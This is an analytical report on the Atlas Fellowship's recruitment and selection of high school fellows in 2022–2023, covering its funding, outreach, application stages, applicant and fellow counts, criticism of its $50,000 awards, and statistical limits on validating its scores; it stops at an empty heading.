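# How the Atlas Fellowship recruited and selected its fellows, 2022–2023

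## What the Atlas Fellowship was and how it looked for applicants in 2022

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and free summer programme for high school students from any country. It took applications in 2022 and 2023, and in November 2023 its staff announced that they would run no more programmes. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney von Arx founded it. Vollmer described it as a "talent search program", meaning one that looks for able people whom existing institutions might miss. Part of its curriculum drew on progress studies, the study of how scientific and economic progress happens, and for a while its unofficial working title was "Progress Fellowship".

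Atlas also had roots in two overlapping communities. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The rationality community, much of it centred on the website LessWrong, studies how to reason and decide better. In his announcement of the second round, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023), Vollmer named both as inspirations, though he hoped to go beyond them. Free summer programmes in the same spirit already existed. SPARC offers talented high school students classes on subjects from causal modelling to cognitive science, along with practice in thinking clearly about their own goals. ESPR is a similar programme in Europe. When a 17-year-old asked on LessWrong for programmes like Atlas, the person who replied named these two. Atlas differed from both in the size of its cash award.

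### The 2022 offer and who paid for it

Von Arx posted the offer on LessWrong on 3 April 2022, under a title beginning *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. About 100 students would each receive $50,000 and a place on an all-expenses-paid summer programme. Anyone in high school, or aged 14 to 19, could apply. A reply under the post confirmed that students who had not finished their first year of college, such as those who had taken a gap year, were also eligible.

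Atlas used the term "fellows" for the students it selected. A larger group, the finalists, received $1,000 and some books. A rejected applicant who wrote about the programme the following year said there were 500 finalists and that each received five books.

It was not entirely clear how fellows could spend the $50,000, and an applicant in April 2022 could reasonably have read the offer as close to cash. Atlas's FAQ, as quoted by a reader, described the money as "professional development funding" and gave travel, textbooks, technology, college tuition and support during unpaid internships as examples. At 18, a fellow could either request part of the money each year, with the remainder paid out after their undergraduate degree, or take it all as a lump sum. A co-founder said in an online discussion that the scholarship was for educational purposes only. The reader who had quoted the FAQ replied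 that the rules seemed to cover anything a fellow could defend as plausibly helping their professional development. Another commenter said there seemed to be no oversight once the lump sum had reached a student's bank account.

Atlas's website listed four sessions between June and August 2022, next to the University of California, Berkeley, campus. Atlas ultimately held five, in Berkeley and near Oxford, and Vollmer reported 111 participants. They came from 18 countries, according to the website, whose last version carried the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023).

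Two funders gave Atlas $5 million each. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA movement. It dated this first grant to March 2022. The other funder was the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. In a mid-2022 update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed Atlas among the 25 grants and investments that its own staff had sourced, rather than its open call or outside recommenders. A hundred scholarships of $50,000 come to $5 million, half of the combined funding.

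The funders and founders described the fellowship's purpose differently. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under work to grow the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks, such as a severe pandemic or nuclear war. The FTX Future Fund described scholarships for "talented and promising high school students" to spend on educational opportunities. On LessWrong, von Arx invited students to pursue their own goals, especially, but not only, ones that would improve the world. A student could do that without being interested in catastrophic risk. People later asked how much Atlas's admissions process selected for such an interest.

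### The case for recruiting at high school age

In the LessWrong announcement, the founders explained that they were looking in high schools because the world "is full of problems that are bottlenecked on talent", and much of that talent was in high school, "rowing to get into Harvard" or doing other things to signal academic ability. Such activities impress admissions officers because they are hard to fake, whether or not they are useful in themselves. The founders said Atlas would give these students the intellectual environment, courage and resources to start on things that matter instead. Vollmer reprinted the passage in 2023.

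Even if important problems lack able people and able teenagers spend a lot of time on their college applications, the argument works only if an award and a week and a half of teaching change what students go on to do. Someone who rows at 16 may well be working on vaccines at 26 without any help from Atlas, in which case the programme has at most helped them start sooner. The remedy is also slightly awkward, because a scholarship with about 100 places worldwide is itself impressive on a college application, and some students will want it for that reason.

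This step needs evidence, and a programme in its first year could not have had any. Vollmer published limited evidence a year later. Several months after the summer, the median fellow reported using everyday rationality techniques, such as noticing when they were confused, about once a week, up from about once a month in a survey before the programme. Vollmer's impression was that the experience had been "fairly transformative" for around 30% of the fellows. Some had sped up their learning of mathematics or computer science, and some had gained the confidence to build their own projects.

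These are self-reports and a founder's judgement, with no comparison group. That matters more than usual here because Atlas looked for students who already pursued projects unprompted, and they would probably have continued anyway. A better test would have followed the finalists alongside the fellows. If the figure of 500 is right, Atlas already had a group of students who had come close to selection and received far less, but it published no such comparison.

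### How word reached students

The LessWrong post appeared one week before the original deadline of 10 April. It reached people who already knew the site's way of thinking. At least one person who replied, a twenty-year-old with an undergraduate degree, was too old to apply and asked about alternatives. Readers who could not apply could still pass the post on, and the 17-year-old who had asked about similar programmes promised to tell friends.

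The Atlas Fellowship (2022) published an outreach guide, a public web page for "friends and partners". It provided messages that partners could edit to suit their own voice and audience, material for social media, and links to Atlas's accounts on Twitter, Instagram, LinkedIn and Facebook. A short summary told prospective applicants to expect two written stages and an invitation-only interview, and promised no essays. Lin was the contact for questions. This approach makes sense for a new organisation with a small staff, since a teacher or club organiser whom students already trust can vouch for an unfamiliar scholarship more credibly than its founders can. It also made Atlas's reach depend on whom its partners knew. Atlas never published a list of those partners or a count of applicants from each channel.

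The guide also gave a new deadline of 17 April. Anyone who had first heard of Atlas from the LessWrong post now had two weeks to apply instead of one. Atlas did not publicly explain the extension. One LessWrong reader suggested that if the founders were getting fewer applications than they wanted, it was probably because nobody had heard of the programme yet, and that word of mouth would fix this in later years.

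Atlas also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it then selected as a fellow, provided the student had not already applied. A LessWrong reader was surprised by this and wrote that the money might tempt people to give a glowing reference to "someone who really isn't that good". Von Arx replied that the reader had misunderstood what nominations were for. Von Arx said that they were an easy way to share the programme with students who might be a good fit, that they were "not a part of our admissions decisions", and that the application did not ask for one. In 2023, Atlas's website also told nominators that a nomination would not improve a student's chances.

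If admissions worked that way, the reply answers the objection, because praise that selectors ignored could not get a weak student in, and the nominator of a weak student would earn nothing. But the prize also paid people for naming students who were likely to win. Olympiad coaches, teachers at selective schools and others who already knew many high achievers were best placed to do that. (Olympiads are national and international school competitions in subjects such as mathematics, the sciences and linguistics.) Someone who knew one promising but unproven student at an ordinary school was less likely to earn the $500.

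The condition about earlier applications was sensible because it stopped people from claiming credit for students Atlas had already reached, though it could not exclude students who would have applied anyway. The prize was a small recruitment cost. If 100 fellows had all come through paid nominations, the prizes would have totaled $50,000, the same as one scholarship. Atlas never published how many nominations it received or how many prizes it paid.

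### The Perse School

The fullest public account of how particular students heard about Atlas is *Atlas Fellowship*, an article in the annual review of the Perse School, an independent school in Cambridge, England. It covers four pupils who won places in 2022. Three were in the lower sixth form, the second-to-last year of school, and heard about Atlas from the school's assistant director of studies. The fourth, who was a year below in Year 11, heard from a languages teacher after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad.

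All four came to Atlas through a member of staff, and by this account none came through LessWrong or social media. It is less clear how the staff had heard about it. They may have received one of the outreach guide's messages, a notice from an olympiad organiser or a tip from a colleague. It is also unclear whether the linguistics olympiad did any recruiting. Its organisers may have passed the announcement on to schools, or the teacher may have thought of a pupil who had just taken part.

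Four of the 111 fellows, about one in 28, came from this one school, which is a lot for a programme open to the whole world. The pupils may well have deserved their places, and four fellows are too few to draw conclusions from about Atlas's outreach in general. Still, a school starts with an advantage if its staff pass on opportunities of this kind and its pupils enter olympiads. A critic later complained, understandably, that olympiad outreach finds students whom others have already identified.

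One of the four said he applied because he was thinking about universities in America, and a ten-day trip to California with a scholarship attached sounded exciting. His reasons differed from those of the students the founders had pictured, who wanted to stop worrying about college and start working on the world's problems. The school's article also described the award as up to $50,000 towards university tuition, which was narrower than Atlas's rules allowed.

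### Outreach beyond the US and UK

Atlas accepted applicants from anywhere, and its figure of 18 countries shows that students in many parts of the world heard about it. The fellows quoted on its website included students from Moldova, Singapore, India and Canada. The Moldovan student had medals from an international chemistry olympiad and a European mathematics olympiad for girls. This is consistent with recruitment through olympiad networks, but the student could have found Atlas in other ways. There is no public breakdown of the 111 fellows by country, so they could have been spread fairly evenly or come mostly from two or three countries.

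Atlas India, a separate strand for Indian students with a smaller scholarship, is the only country-specific effort that is documented, and only in outline. The rejected applicant who counted the finalists reported that each scholarship was worth $12,000 and included 20 of them in an estimate of Atlas's costs. The total of $240,000 is less than the cost of five scholarships at the main rate. It is unknown whether Atlas counted these students in its total of 111. A finalist in the same discussion also mentioned an "Atlas China" but gave no details.

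A second piece of evidence for Atlas's outreach in India is on its website, in text that seems to be left over from an earlier page. It lists a national top 1,000 rank in JEE Main, the entrance examination for India's engineering colleges, as a sign of exceptional intellectual ability. Around a million students sit the examination each year. The text includes a question about what "the student" does when faced with a challenge, whereas the site's main criteria address the applicant as "you", which suggests that it was written for nominators, perhaps teachers. If so, Atlas was asking them to think first of students in roughly the top 0.1% of examinees, although the same passage also accepted original research or a passion project as evidence. Atlas published nothing about who ran the Indian outreach, which schools or coaching centres they approached, or how many students in India applied.

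## The 2022 application and the number of applicants

In April 2022, the Atlas application had three stages. The fellowship's outreach guide described them as a short written form that took less than an hour, a longer written application that took three to five hours, and an interview by invitation only.

This order was sensible because Stage 1 took so little effort that a student who had never heard of Atlas could try it on a whim, and the interviews, which took the most staff time, came last. A high school student commented on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that two online steps and an interview did not make it impossible to "Goodhart" the application, but did delay it. To Goodhart the application meant to chase whatever it measured without having the underlying quality. A student who had help with the written answers might still have to defend them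 in the interview.

It is less clear whether Stage 1 eliminated anyone. The guide called only the interview "invite-only", which suggests that everyone who completed the short form could go on to the long one. But in 2023 Atlas told applicants whether they had progressed to Stage 2, and it may have done the same in 2022.

### What "no essays" meant

Atlas promised "No essays" in the guide, although the second stage of the application involved up to five hours of writing. It seems to have meant the personal essays that American colleges ask for, which applicants often redraft for weeks with help from teachers or paid advisers. On the last version of its website, the Atlas Fellowship (2023) told students that it was not running a college application and wanted "fresh and weird arguments", analytical thinking and solutions to puzzles, "not polished essays". Applicants still wrote prose, but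 mostly about problems that Atlas had set.

In principle this makes the application fairer, because a family can more easily pay someone to polish a personal statement than to supply original thinking about an unfamiliar question. One 2022 finalist doubted that it worked. They wrote that they had not faked anything, but firmly believed that answers had to be framed in a certain way to get even minimal attention from the selectors, and that applicants could work out this framing from Atlas's website. They found this quite similar to applying to American colleges, and thought that students at elite schools had more practice at it.

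The finalist had done well in the process, so difficulty with the questions does not fully explain the complaint, but they had not seen how Atlas marked the answers. Atlas could have tested the claim by giving its markers the same reasoning in both polished and clumsy prose and comparing the scores. It published neither a marking scheme nor examples of successful answers.

### The questions and the interviews

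The four fellows from the Perse School described the questions in the most detail, in the school's article *Atlas Fellowship*. The written application covered a wide range of scientific and philosophical topics. One fellow said it tested ethical and quantitative reasoning and forced them to think in new ways. Another recalled having to choose an unsolved problem and describe an initial approach to it, and said the selectors cared more about the thought process than the "right" answer.

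A third fellow remembered having to predict the number of people in the year 3000. Applicants could include "digital people", which the fellow explained as human brains uploaded to computers. The top end of the fellow's estimate was 50 quintillion, about six billion times the present population. Someone who counted only biological humans on Earth might reasonably have answered ten billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from deciding who counts as a person and whether uploading will ever be possible. The question is a good test of how someone handles uncertainty, because a marker can follow the assumptions without agreeing with the number.

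The question was also easier for applicants who had already read about digital people, an idea familiar in the rationality and EA communities but very strange almost everywhere else. Atlas helped the others by mentioning digital people in the question, but applicants who already knew the idea would have had more to say.

In their online interviews, the Perse fellows either expanded on their written answers or worked through new problems on the spot, on subjects from physics to economics. The fourth fellow, who described himself as very focused on maths, thought Atlas had chosen him because it wanted students who had "gone out of their way to do their own thing". This was his guess, but it suggests that Atlas learned about applicants' past projects at some point in the process and considered more than the set problems.

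An applicant who had just submitted Stage 2 told von Arx on LessWrong that the questions were challenging and had forced them to think in ways that most scholarship applications do not. This praise is somewhat weaker evidence because the applicant was writing publicly to one of the people who would decide on their application. The Perse fellows had already won their places and had little reason to flatter Atlas, but winning also gave them reason to think well of the process. The public accounts by 2022 applicants include no detailed description of the questions from anyone who was rejected early.

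The LessWrong applicant also asked whether the questions were representative of what the summer programme taught. Atlas seems to have intended some overlap. It collected further reading in an undated resource gallery so that applicants could "dive deeper into the content we cover" on their own. On the same page, Atlas asked them for a minute's feedback on applying, but it did not publish the responses.

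### The essay on AI risk

A 2022 fellow, whom Atlas later hired to help teach at two of its summer sessions, wrote that applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The subject mattered to Atlas's funders. The fellow argued that the size of the scholarship gave applicants a strong incentive to understand the essay properly and build a thoughtful counterargument.

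Neither Atlas nor the fellow publicly identified the essay. On Atlas's website, the fellow from Moldova recalled that the selection process included "articles" that made her question things she usually took for granted, so there was probably more than one reading. The stage at which applicants read the essay is also unclear, though a long reading fits more easily into the stage that took three to five hours than into the form that took less than one.

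The fellow thought the exercise might be worthwhile even for rejected applicants, because many of them came from olympiads and had probably never thought deeply about AI risk. This is reasonable, because most of the teenagers who encountered Atlas's ideas did so through the application. Atlas had room for about a hundred students, and many times that number applied. But the benefit depends on how many people read the essay and whether they remembered it a year later, and there is no evidence on either.

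If anything, the exercise slightly favoured sceptics over students who already worried about AI, because sceptics could simply explain their doubts, while students who accepted the essay's conclusion had to find something wrong with it. Prior knowledge is a more likely source of advantage. A regular LessWrong reader would have known the standard arguments about AI risk and the standard replies, and could have written a good counterargument in an hour, while an equally able chemist from a school where nobody discussed AI risk had to start from nothing. Markers could have allowed for this by giving credit for originality, but nobody outside Atlas can tell whether they did without seeing the essay, the instructions or the marking scheme.

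### How many students applied

The most specific figure comes from *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*, a guide by Lumiere Education, a college-preparation company that runs research programmes for high school students. The guide reports that Atlas selected 128 fellows from over 7,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of 1.8%. It gives no source for either count, and neither appears in Atlas's announcements or on the surviving version of its website.

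These figures are uncertain, partly because the guide does not say which year they cover. It mentions Atlas's launch in 2022 just before giving them, so they probably refer to the first round, but the scholarship it describes is the smaller one offered in 2023. The guide is also out of date. It gives its last update as September 2025, after Atlas had closed, yet still says that applications for 2024 will tentatively open in mid-May. But a number as exact as 128 seems unlikely to be invented, and the guide's sample question, test scores and award amounts match Atlas's website. Lumiere Education may have taken the figures from an Atlas page or newsletter that is no longer available.

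A second figure gives the first some support. In August 2023 a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism compiled a table of growth figures, many of them rough, from projects in and around the EA movement. The table lists 2,475 "high-quality applications" to Atlas in 2022, defined as applicants with outstanding scores on the SAT, PSAT or ACT, American standardised tests for college-bound students.

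The total must have been higher than 2,475, because Atlas took applications from all over the world and many students abroad never sit these tests, so 7,000 is plausible. If both figures are right, about 35% of applicants had outstanding scores, a surprisingly high share for a free application open to almost any teenager. Perhaps outreach through olympiads and selective schools mostly reached such students, or students with ordinary scores saw the words "exceptionally talented" and did not apply. The definition of "outstanding" may also have been generous.

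### 128, 120 or 111 fellows

*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* described the founders' plan for about 100 fellows, and the Perse School's article also said that Atlas had invited "just 100 students". Later figures are all higher and differ from one another.

| Number | Who reported it | What it appears to count | Share of 7,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Lumiere Education | Fellows selected | 1.8% |
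| 120 | A rejected applicant, in an estimate of costs | 100 full scholarships and 20 in Atlas India | 1.7% |
| 111 | Vollmer and Atlas's website | Fellows at the five 2022 programmes | 1.6% |

The best-supported figure is 111, because it comes from Atlas and refers to something its staff could count directly. The weakest as a count of people is 120, because it comes from a cost estimate and the 100 may be the number in the original announcement.

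Atlas may have offered places to 128 students but enrolled only 111, because 17 declined, could not get a visa or had examinations at the wrong time. That would be about 13% of those selected, which is believable for an international programme with a few months' notice. The larger number may instead have included Atlas India, although if Atlas India did have 20 students, this would leave 108 in the main programme, close to 111 but not equal to it. The figure of 128 may also be wrong. For most purposes it matters little which figure is used, since the acceptance rate changes by only a quarter of a percentage point.

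A rejected applicant put the number of finalists at 500. With 7,000 applicants in total, that would mean about 7% became finalists and roughly 9% received an award, counting the fellows. The 500 is a round number from someone outside the organisation and may have been a planned maximum.

### What the acceptance rate depends on

The 1.8% acceptance rate, which is lower than that of most universities, depends heavily on what counts as an application. If the 7,000 includes everyone who submitted a Stage 1 form, many of them may have spent half an hour on it and gone no further. If, purely for illustration, half of them completed Stage 2, the 128 fellows would be 3.7% of the people who finished the written application. If one in five completed it, the figure would be 9%. University applicants have usually written essays and often paid a fee before they are counted, so a fair comparison would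 start from Stage 2.

A more cautious estimate uses the figure of 2,475 instead of Lumiere Education's total. If at least that many students applied, even 128 fellows would be at most about 5% of applicants. Atlas was very selective on any of these numbers, though a student who finished the long application had better odds than the headline rate.

The acceptance rate also helps in judging the argument that the scholarship motivated careful reading. With a 1.8% chance of winning $50,000, an applicant's expected winnings were about $900, or at least $150 an hour for someone who spent up to six hours on the written stages. Few teenagers can earn that much. Students do not usually make this calculation, but the prize was large enough to make a long and unusual application worth finishing.

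Atlas never published how many students submitted each written stage, how many it interviewed, or how many turned down a place. It is unclear whether every finalist had an interview. Atlas said its individual interviews in 2023 lasted half an hour. At that length, interviewing the roughly 600 finalists and fellows would have taken about 300 hours. A small staff could have done this with help, but Atlas could also have chosen many of the finalists on their written answers alone.

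## The criticism of February 2023 and the replies to it

In December 2022 Atlas received another $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy, which described its work as "applied research for developing large-scale talent search and scholarship programs". A student whom Atlas had rejected saw the grant mentioned in a newsletter for effective altruists in London. The student had attended SPARC and was friends with many Atlas fellows. In February 2023 the student asked on the EA Forum why high school students needed $50,000 each, and added a list of questions about how Atlas spent its money and chose its fellows.

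The post drew 15 answers, none from the people who ran Atlas. One organiser commented separately that they did not plan to respond, because the post had leaked documents and made accusations against a student in the programme, which they did not want to encourage. They also mentioned that Atlas had been discussing how to get "disagreeable people" to apply. It was reasonable not to respond to the accusations, but the critic had also asked which countries the fellows came from, which Atlas could have answered in one line. Fellows, one of whom had also worked for Atlas, and readers with no connection to it defended the programme instead.

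### Would $25,000 have been enough?

SPARC and ESPR had run for close to a decade without scholarships on this scale, and the critic pointed out that many of their alumni went to universities such as MIT and Oxford. The critic guessed that $25,000 would have attracted 80–90% of the same applicants, and suspected that even $5,000 with no conditions would have attracted just as many good ones.

One reader replied that impact is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people achieve far more than everyone else. It could then be worth an extra $45,000 to attract one student from the 99th percentile of potential impact instead of ten from the 95th. The argument is reasonable in principle, but it leaves open whether the exceptional student would have turned down the smaller award.

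The critic's own guess allows a rough estimate of whether the larger award was worth its cost. If Atlas had offered $25,000 and lost 10% of the students it would have chosen, it would have saved $250,000 for every ten fellows and given the one empty place to the next student on its list. On these numbers, the larger award cost $250,000 for each fellow it kept, or $125,000 if the loss would have been 20%. That is a lot to pay for the difference between a fellow and a runner-up, who was probably almost as good, given the thousands of applicants. But it may be cheap if the smaller award would have lost the most exceptional students, who tend to have other offers.

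Nobody in the thread had data on how much money it took to attract good people. The critic cited programmes that had done so with little money, including one that offered about $500 and another whose grants the critic put in the thousands of dollars. A reader replied that there was no evidence about whom the $500 had attracted, and that the other programme's grants were closer to $10,000. The reader would have preferred an award of $10,000 to $30,000, but admitted to having no good data either.

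Atlas could at least have asked its fellows whether they would have come for less money. MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, asked its alumni a similar question, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and people who have already received the money may misremember how much it mattered. Even so, asking the Atlas fellows would have given the debate a figure to start from.

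Other defenders cared more about what fellows could do with the $50,000 than about whether it attracted them. One recalled selling corporate software and teaching maths to pay for their early research, and thought a young person with $50,000 would have far more freedom. They compared Atlas to the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. A sceptic doubted that Atlas had attracted applicants of that calibre in its first year, and thought a promising young person with a good project could get an EA grant anyway. Someone else replied that such grants take a long time to arrive, whereas a fellow who already had the money could start right away.

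Another reader asked why Atlas limited the money to academic expenses if the aim was freedom, and the defender conceded the point. There was also little spending to judge by. One fellow reported that most of the fellows they had talked to had barely touched their scholarships.

If the money was mainly for projects, Atlas could have chosen the fellows first and then given each of them what their plans required, instead of promising everyone the same sum in advance. Advertising $50,000 makes more sense as a way to attract applicants, but a large prize also brings in more people who mainly want the prize, and the selectors then have to identify them. One reader called the offer an "anti-filter" for dedication, and another worried about attracting grifters.

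### Did the fellows need the money?

The critic thought "talent search" suggested looking for able students from poor or under-resourced backgrounds. Friends of the critic who were fellows had said that many fellows' parents could already pay for college. Another reader had always taken the phrase to mean finding top talent anywhere, but looked it up and found that the critic's meaning was also common. The founders' original announcement had not promised to search for poor students specifically.

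A fellow answered with the results of a poll that Vollmer had taken, apparently to learn who would benefit from a scholarship covering the full cost of college. Between 50 and 60 fellows responded. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and nine already had a full scholarship. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them take out fewer loans. When asked about their choice of college, 23 said they could attend a better one if money were not a concern.

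The poll is the broadest evidence in the thread about the fellows' finances, and it counts against the critic's version. Only about one in eight respondents had parents who were paying for everything. But a reader objected that the question was badly worded, because even a 1% chance that their answers would lead to more money gave fellows a reason to say they would benefit. The fellow partly agreed but did not think this incentive was enough to make people lie. From their own conversations, they counted 12 fellows who could not easily afford college and five who could.

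The objection about wording applies mainly to the 36. Fellows whose parents were paying for everything had less reason to hide it, though some may also have kept quiet in the hope of a larger scholarship. About half of the 111 fellows responded, and those without money worries may well have ignored a poll about scholarships.

The poll also measured something narrower than poverty, since a family can be comfortable by the standards of almost any country and still be unable to pay for four years at a private American university. The fellow who described the poll expected to owe about $150,000 after attending a top university, even with the Atlas money. That is a real need, but it does not show that Atlas found students from poor families, which the critic had asked about. Family income or the parents' education would have been more informative, but the thread contains neither.

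One defender argued that wealthy fellows were a reason to pay more, because students who do not need money are harder to attract with it. The defender added that children's earnings resemble their parents', so some of the people with the greatest potential will come from rich families. Taken literally, this argument would mean offering the largest scholarships to the richest applicants. A student for whom $50,000 makes little difference might be more interested in the summer programme and the other fellows, which Atlas could have offered without the cash.

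The freedom argument is stronger for some of these students. One fellow, whose family could pay for college in full, was considering a year abroad with a company that might not pay them. The scholarship could fund that year, which their parents probably would not have done.

### Reaching students whom others had missed

The critic also complained that Atlas seemed to identify many fellows by traditional methods, such as contacting olympiad communities around the world, even though students with medals have already been noticed.

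The complaint is partly right, since such outreach will miss an able student whose school has no olympiad club. But it treats being recognized as talented as the same thing as being found by someone who can help. A national olympiad committee may know that a girl in a small country is brilliant at chemistry but be unable to pay for her degree or introduce her to a researcher, both of which Atlas could do.

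A fair test would be to count how many fellows had received a large scholarship or a place at a programme like SPARC before they applied. If most of them had, Atlas was paying to find people whom similar organisations had already helped. Olympiad outreach was a reasonable shortcut if most had only a medal. SPARC accepted the critic and Atlas did not, so the two programmes did not always choose the same people, but they were drawing on some of the same applicants.

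One finalist in this thread thought that Atlas's questions rewarded a way of framing answers that elite schools teach. If they were right, wider outreach alone would have changed little, because more students from ordinary schools would have applied but then been rejected at the written stage.

The finalist wanted Atlas to continue but suggested awarding $20,000 to students in most of the world, including much of Africa, South America, India and China, and $10,000 to those in the United States, Canada, Britain and the remaining regions. Atlas did the opposite, offering a smaller scholarship for Atlas India than for the main programme. A smaller sum goes further in India, but Indian students who want to study in America have to pay American prices.

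### Can an application predict what a teenager will do?

Another commenter doubted the methods themselves. They wrote that the evidence for common measures, such as personality tests, was mixed, and that applicants could manipulate them. They added that teenagers change quickly, so a ranking at 16 might not hold for long. The commenter wanted more information to be sure that Atlas was not selecting only for personality, involvement in EA or fluency in its language.

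Applicants' accounts of the 2022 process mention no personality test, so that part of the criticism may have been about something Atlas did not use. The worry about fluency fits the 2022 process better, because applicants who had already read about AI risk had a head start on the essay. Another reader raised nearly the opposite concern, that a programme like Atlas would choose privileged students who were unlikely to share the aims of EA. Both concerns could be valid, since a student can write fluently about EA without agreeing with it. Two months later, in April 2023, the organisers commented publicly on what admissions selected for.

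The point about development is harder to answer. Atlas accepted applicants aged 14 to 19, and a 19-year-old has had several more years to read and build things. If selectors used the same standard for everyone, they favoured the oldest applicants. If they made allowances for age, they had to guess how a 14-year-old would turn out.

### How the EA group at Yale tested its scores

An organisation can check whether its application scores are predictive by comparing them with what admitted students do later. The EA student group at Yale University did this for an introductory EA discussion course. The group had advised others to be selective in admissions, then noticed that a few people who had barely got in were becoming some of its most active members.

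Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the group had usually admitted the 15 or so with the highest total scores. Organisers then ranked the participants in each cohort by their later engagement, from dropping out of the course (lowest) to becoming president of the group (highest). They compared this ranking with the ranking by interview score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

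| Cohort | People interviewed | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The group concluded that its scores had not helped, withdrew its advice and planned to admit everyone above a basic standard. This was a sensible practical decision, because interviews took a lot of time and had shown no benefit. But the results are weak evidence that the scores were useless. The confidence intervals are so wide that every cohort's results are compatible with a correlation of 0.5, which would be good for any selection method.

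The EA group at the London School of Economics ran a similar analysis after rejecting about 60% of its applicants. Total scores did not predict engagement there either. Interview scores did predict how well people contributed to the course's discussions, and the written application added almost nothing to that prediction. This is not very surprising, because the interviews were also group discussions and some of the same people probably judged both. By analogy, Atlas's puzzles might have been better at predicting who would enjoy its summer classes than who would do important work ten years later.

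### Range restriction

Readers of the Yale analysis raised a more basic problem. The group had looked for a correlation only among people it had admitted, who all had fairly high scores. Such a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction. One reader compared it to professional basketball, where height has little to do with a player's pay, although teams are right to prefer tall players.

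The Yale organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, so range restriction should have been milder there. The correlations in those cohorts were −0.23 and 0.01, so range restriction does not look like the whole explanation. But the cohorts were so small that chance could easily have hidden a real relationship.

Atlas would have had a much worse version of the problem. A standard formula gives its size:

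r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between scores and later outcomes among all applicants, r′ is the same correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. When u is 1, the two correlations are equal. As u shrinks, the admitted students' scores become more alike while everything else that affects their outcomes varies as much as before, so r′ falls towards zero.

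If scores are normally distributed and Atlas admitted the top 1.8% on score alone, then u, the ratio of the standard deviation of fellows' scores to that of all applicants' scores, is about 0.33. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would then fall to about 0.19 among the fellows. At Yale, admitting the top half of interviewees would have reduced a correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.33.

Even with outcomes for all 111 fellows, Atlas would have had roughly an even chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.19 from zero at the usual significance level. It could therefore have had a useful scoring system and found no evidence that it worked. This calculation simplifies Atlas's admissions process, which used several stages and human judgement. If factors other than the score decided some places, the fellows' scores would have varied more and the correlation would have shrunk less.

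Following the finalists as well would have helped. If there were 500 of them, they and the fellows together made up roughly the top tenth of applicants. The correlation in the combined group would be only slightly higher, at about 0.23, but easy to detect with more than 600 people. Atlas would also have had to account for the summer programme and $50,000 that fellows received, because any benefit from these would make the scores look more predictive than they were.

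### Comparing fellows with near-misses

Researchers could measure that benefit by comparing students just above the cutoff with those just below it. Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, proposed this comparison because the two groups should be similar in everything except admission. She found that none of the programmes had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, although all of them turned away most applicants, scored them numerically and had their contact details. Researchers could use public career records instead of a survey.

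For Atlas, this would have meant comparing the weakest fellows with the strongest finalists, if it had kept a ranking. A reader of the audit objected that such a comparison leaves out the people who matter most, because in the reader's experience organisers run a programme mainly for its best three participants, who are nowhere near the cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without the programme. Her reply also weakens the case for paying $50,000 to attract rare talent, although the money might still have changed what the best fellows chose to work on.

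## The 2023 application, the selection criteria and the closure

In 2023 Atlas cut its scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000. Vollmer announced the new amount in April in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, without giving a reason for the cut. Atlas still planned for up to 100 fellows. Finalists would still receive $1,000 each, and now a free book, but there would be at most 100 of them, down from the 500 that the February critic reported in *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*. On these figures, giving out every cash award would have cost $1.1 million in 2023, a fifth of the $5.5 million for 2022.

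The summer programme remained free and lasted 11 days. On its website, the Atlas Fellowship listed one session in July and one in August, both in the San Francisco Bay Area, and told fellows to expect 20 to 30 others at each. Two sessions of that size hold about 60 people, so Atlas could have reached 100 only by adding the sessions it had tentatively planned for November and December "if we receive many high-quality applications".

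The minimum age also fell from 14 to 13, but students who had already started college could no longer apply. In 2022, college students had been eligible until the end of their first year.

### The stages and their deadlines

| Stage | What applicants did | Time needed | 2023 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Preliminary application | 30–60 minutes | Due 30 April, or 14 May for late applications |
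| Stage 2 | Short written answers | 2–5 hours | Due 16 May |
| Stage 3 | A 30-minute video interview, possibly followed by further individual or group interviews | 30–90 minutes | 22–28 May |

Atlas planned to tell all applicants the result on 10 June. An applicant who completed every stage would have spent 3 to 7.5 hours on the application, which fits the website's overall estimate of 5 hours.

Atlas assessed Stage 1 forms as they arrived and promised a decision within three weeks, but a student who applied on 30 April had only 16 days until Stage 2 was due, and one who applied on 14 May had only two days. Either Atlas decided these cases much faster than it had promised, or it let students begin Stage 2 without a decision.

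Vollmer told late applicants that the only downside was having less time for Stage 2. This could still be serious for a student who had to find up to five hours in two days, perhaps during school examinations. Students with a well-informed teacher or a friend in the programme were more likely to hear about Atlas early and avoid the problem.

### The gene puzzle

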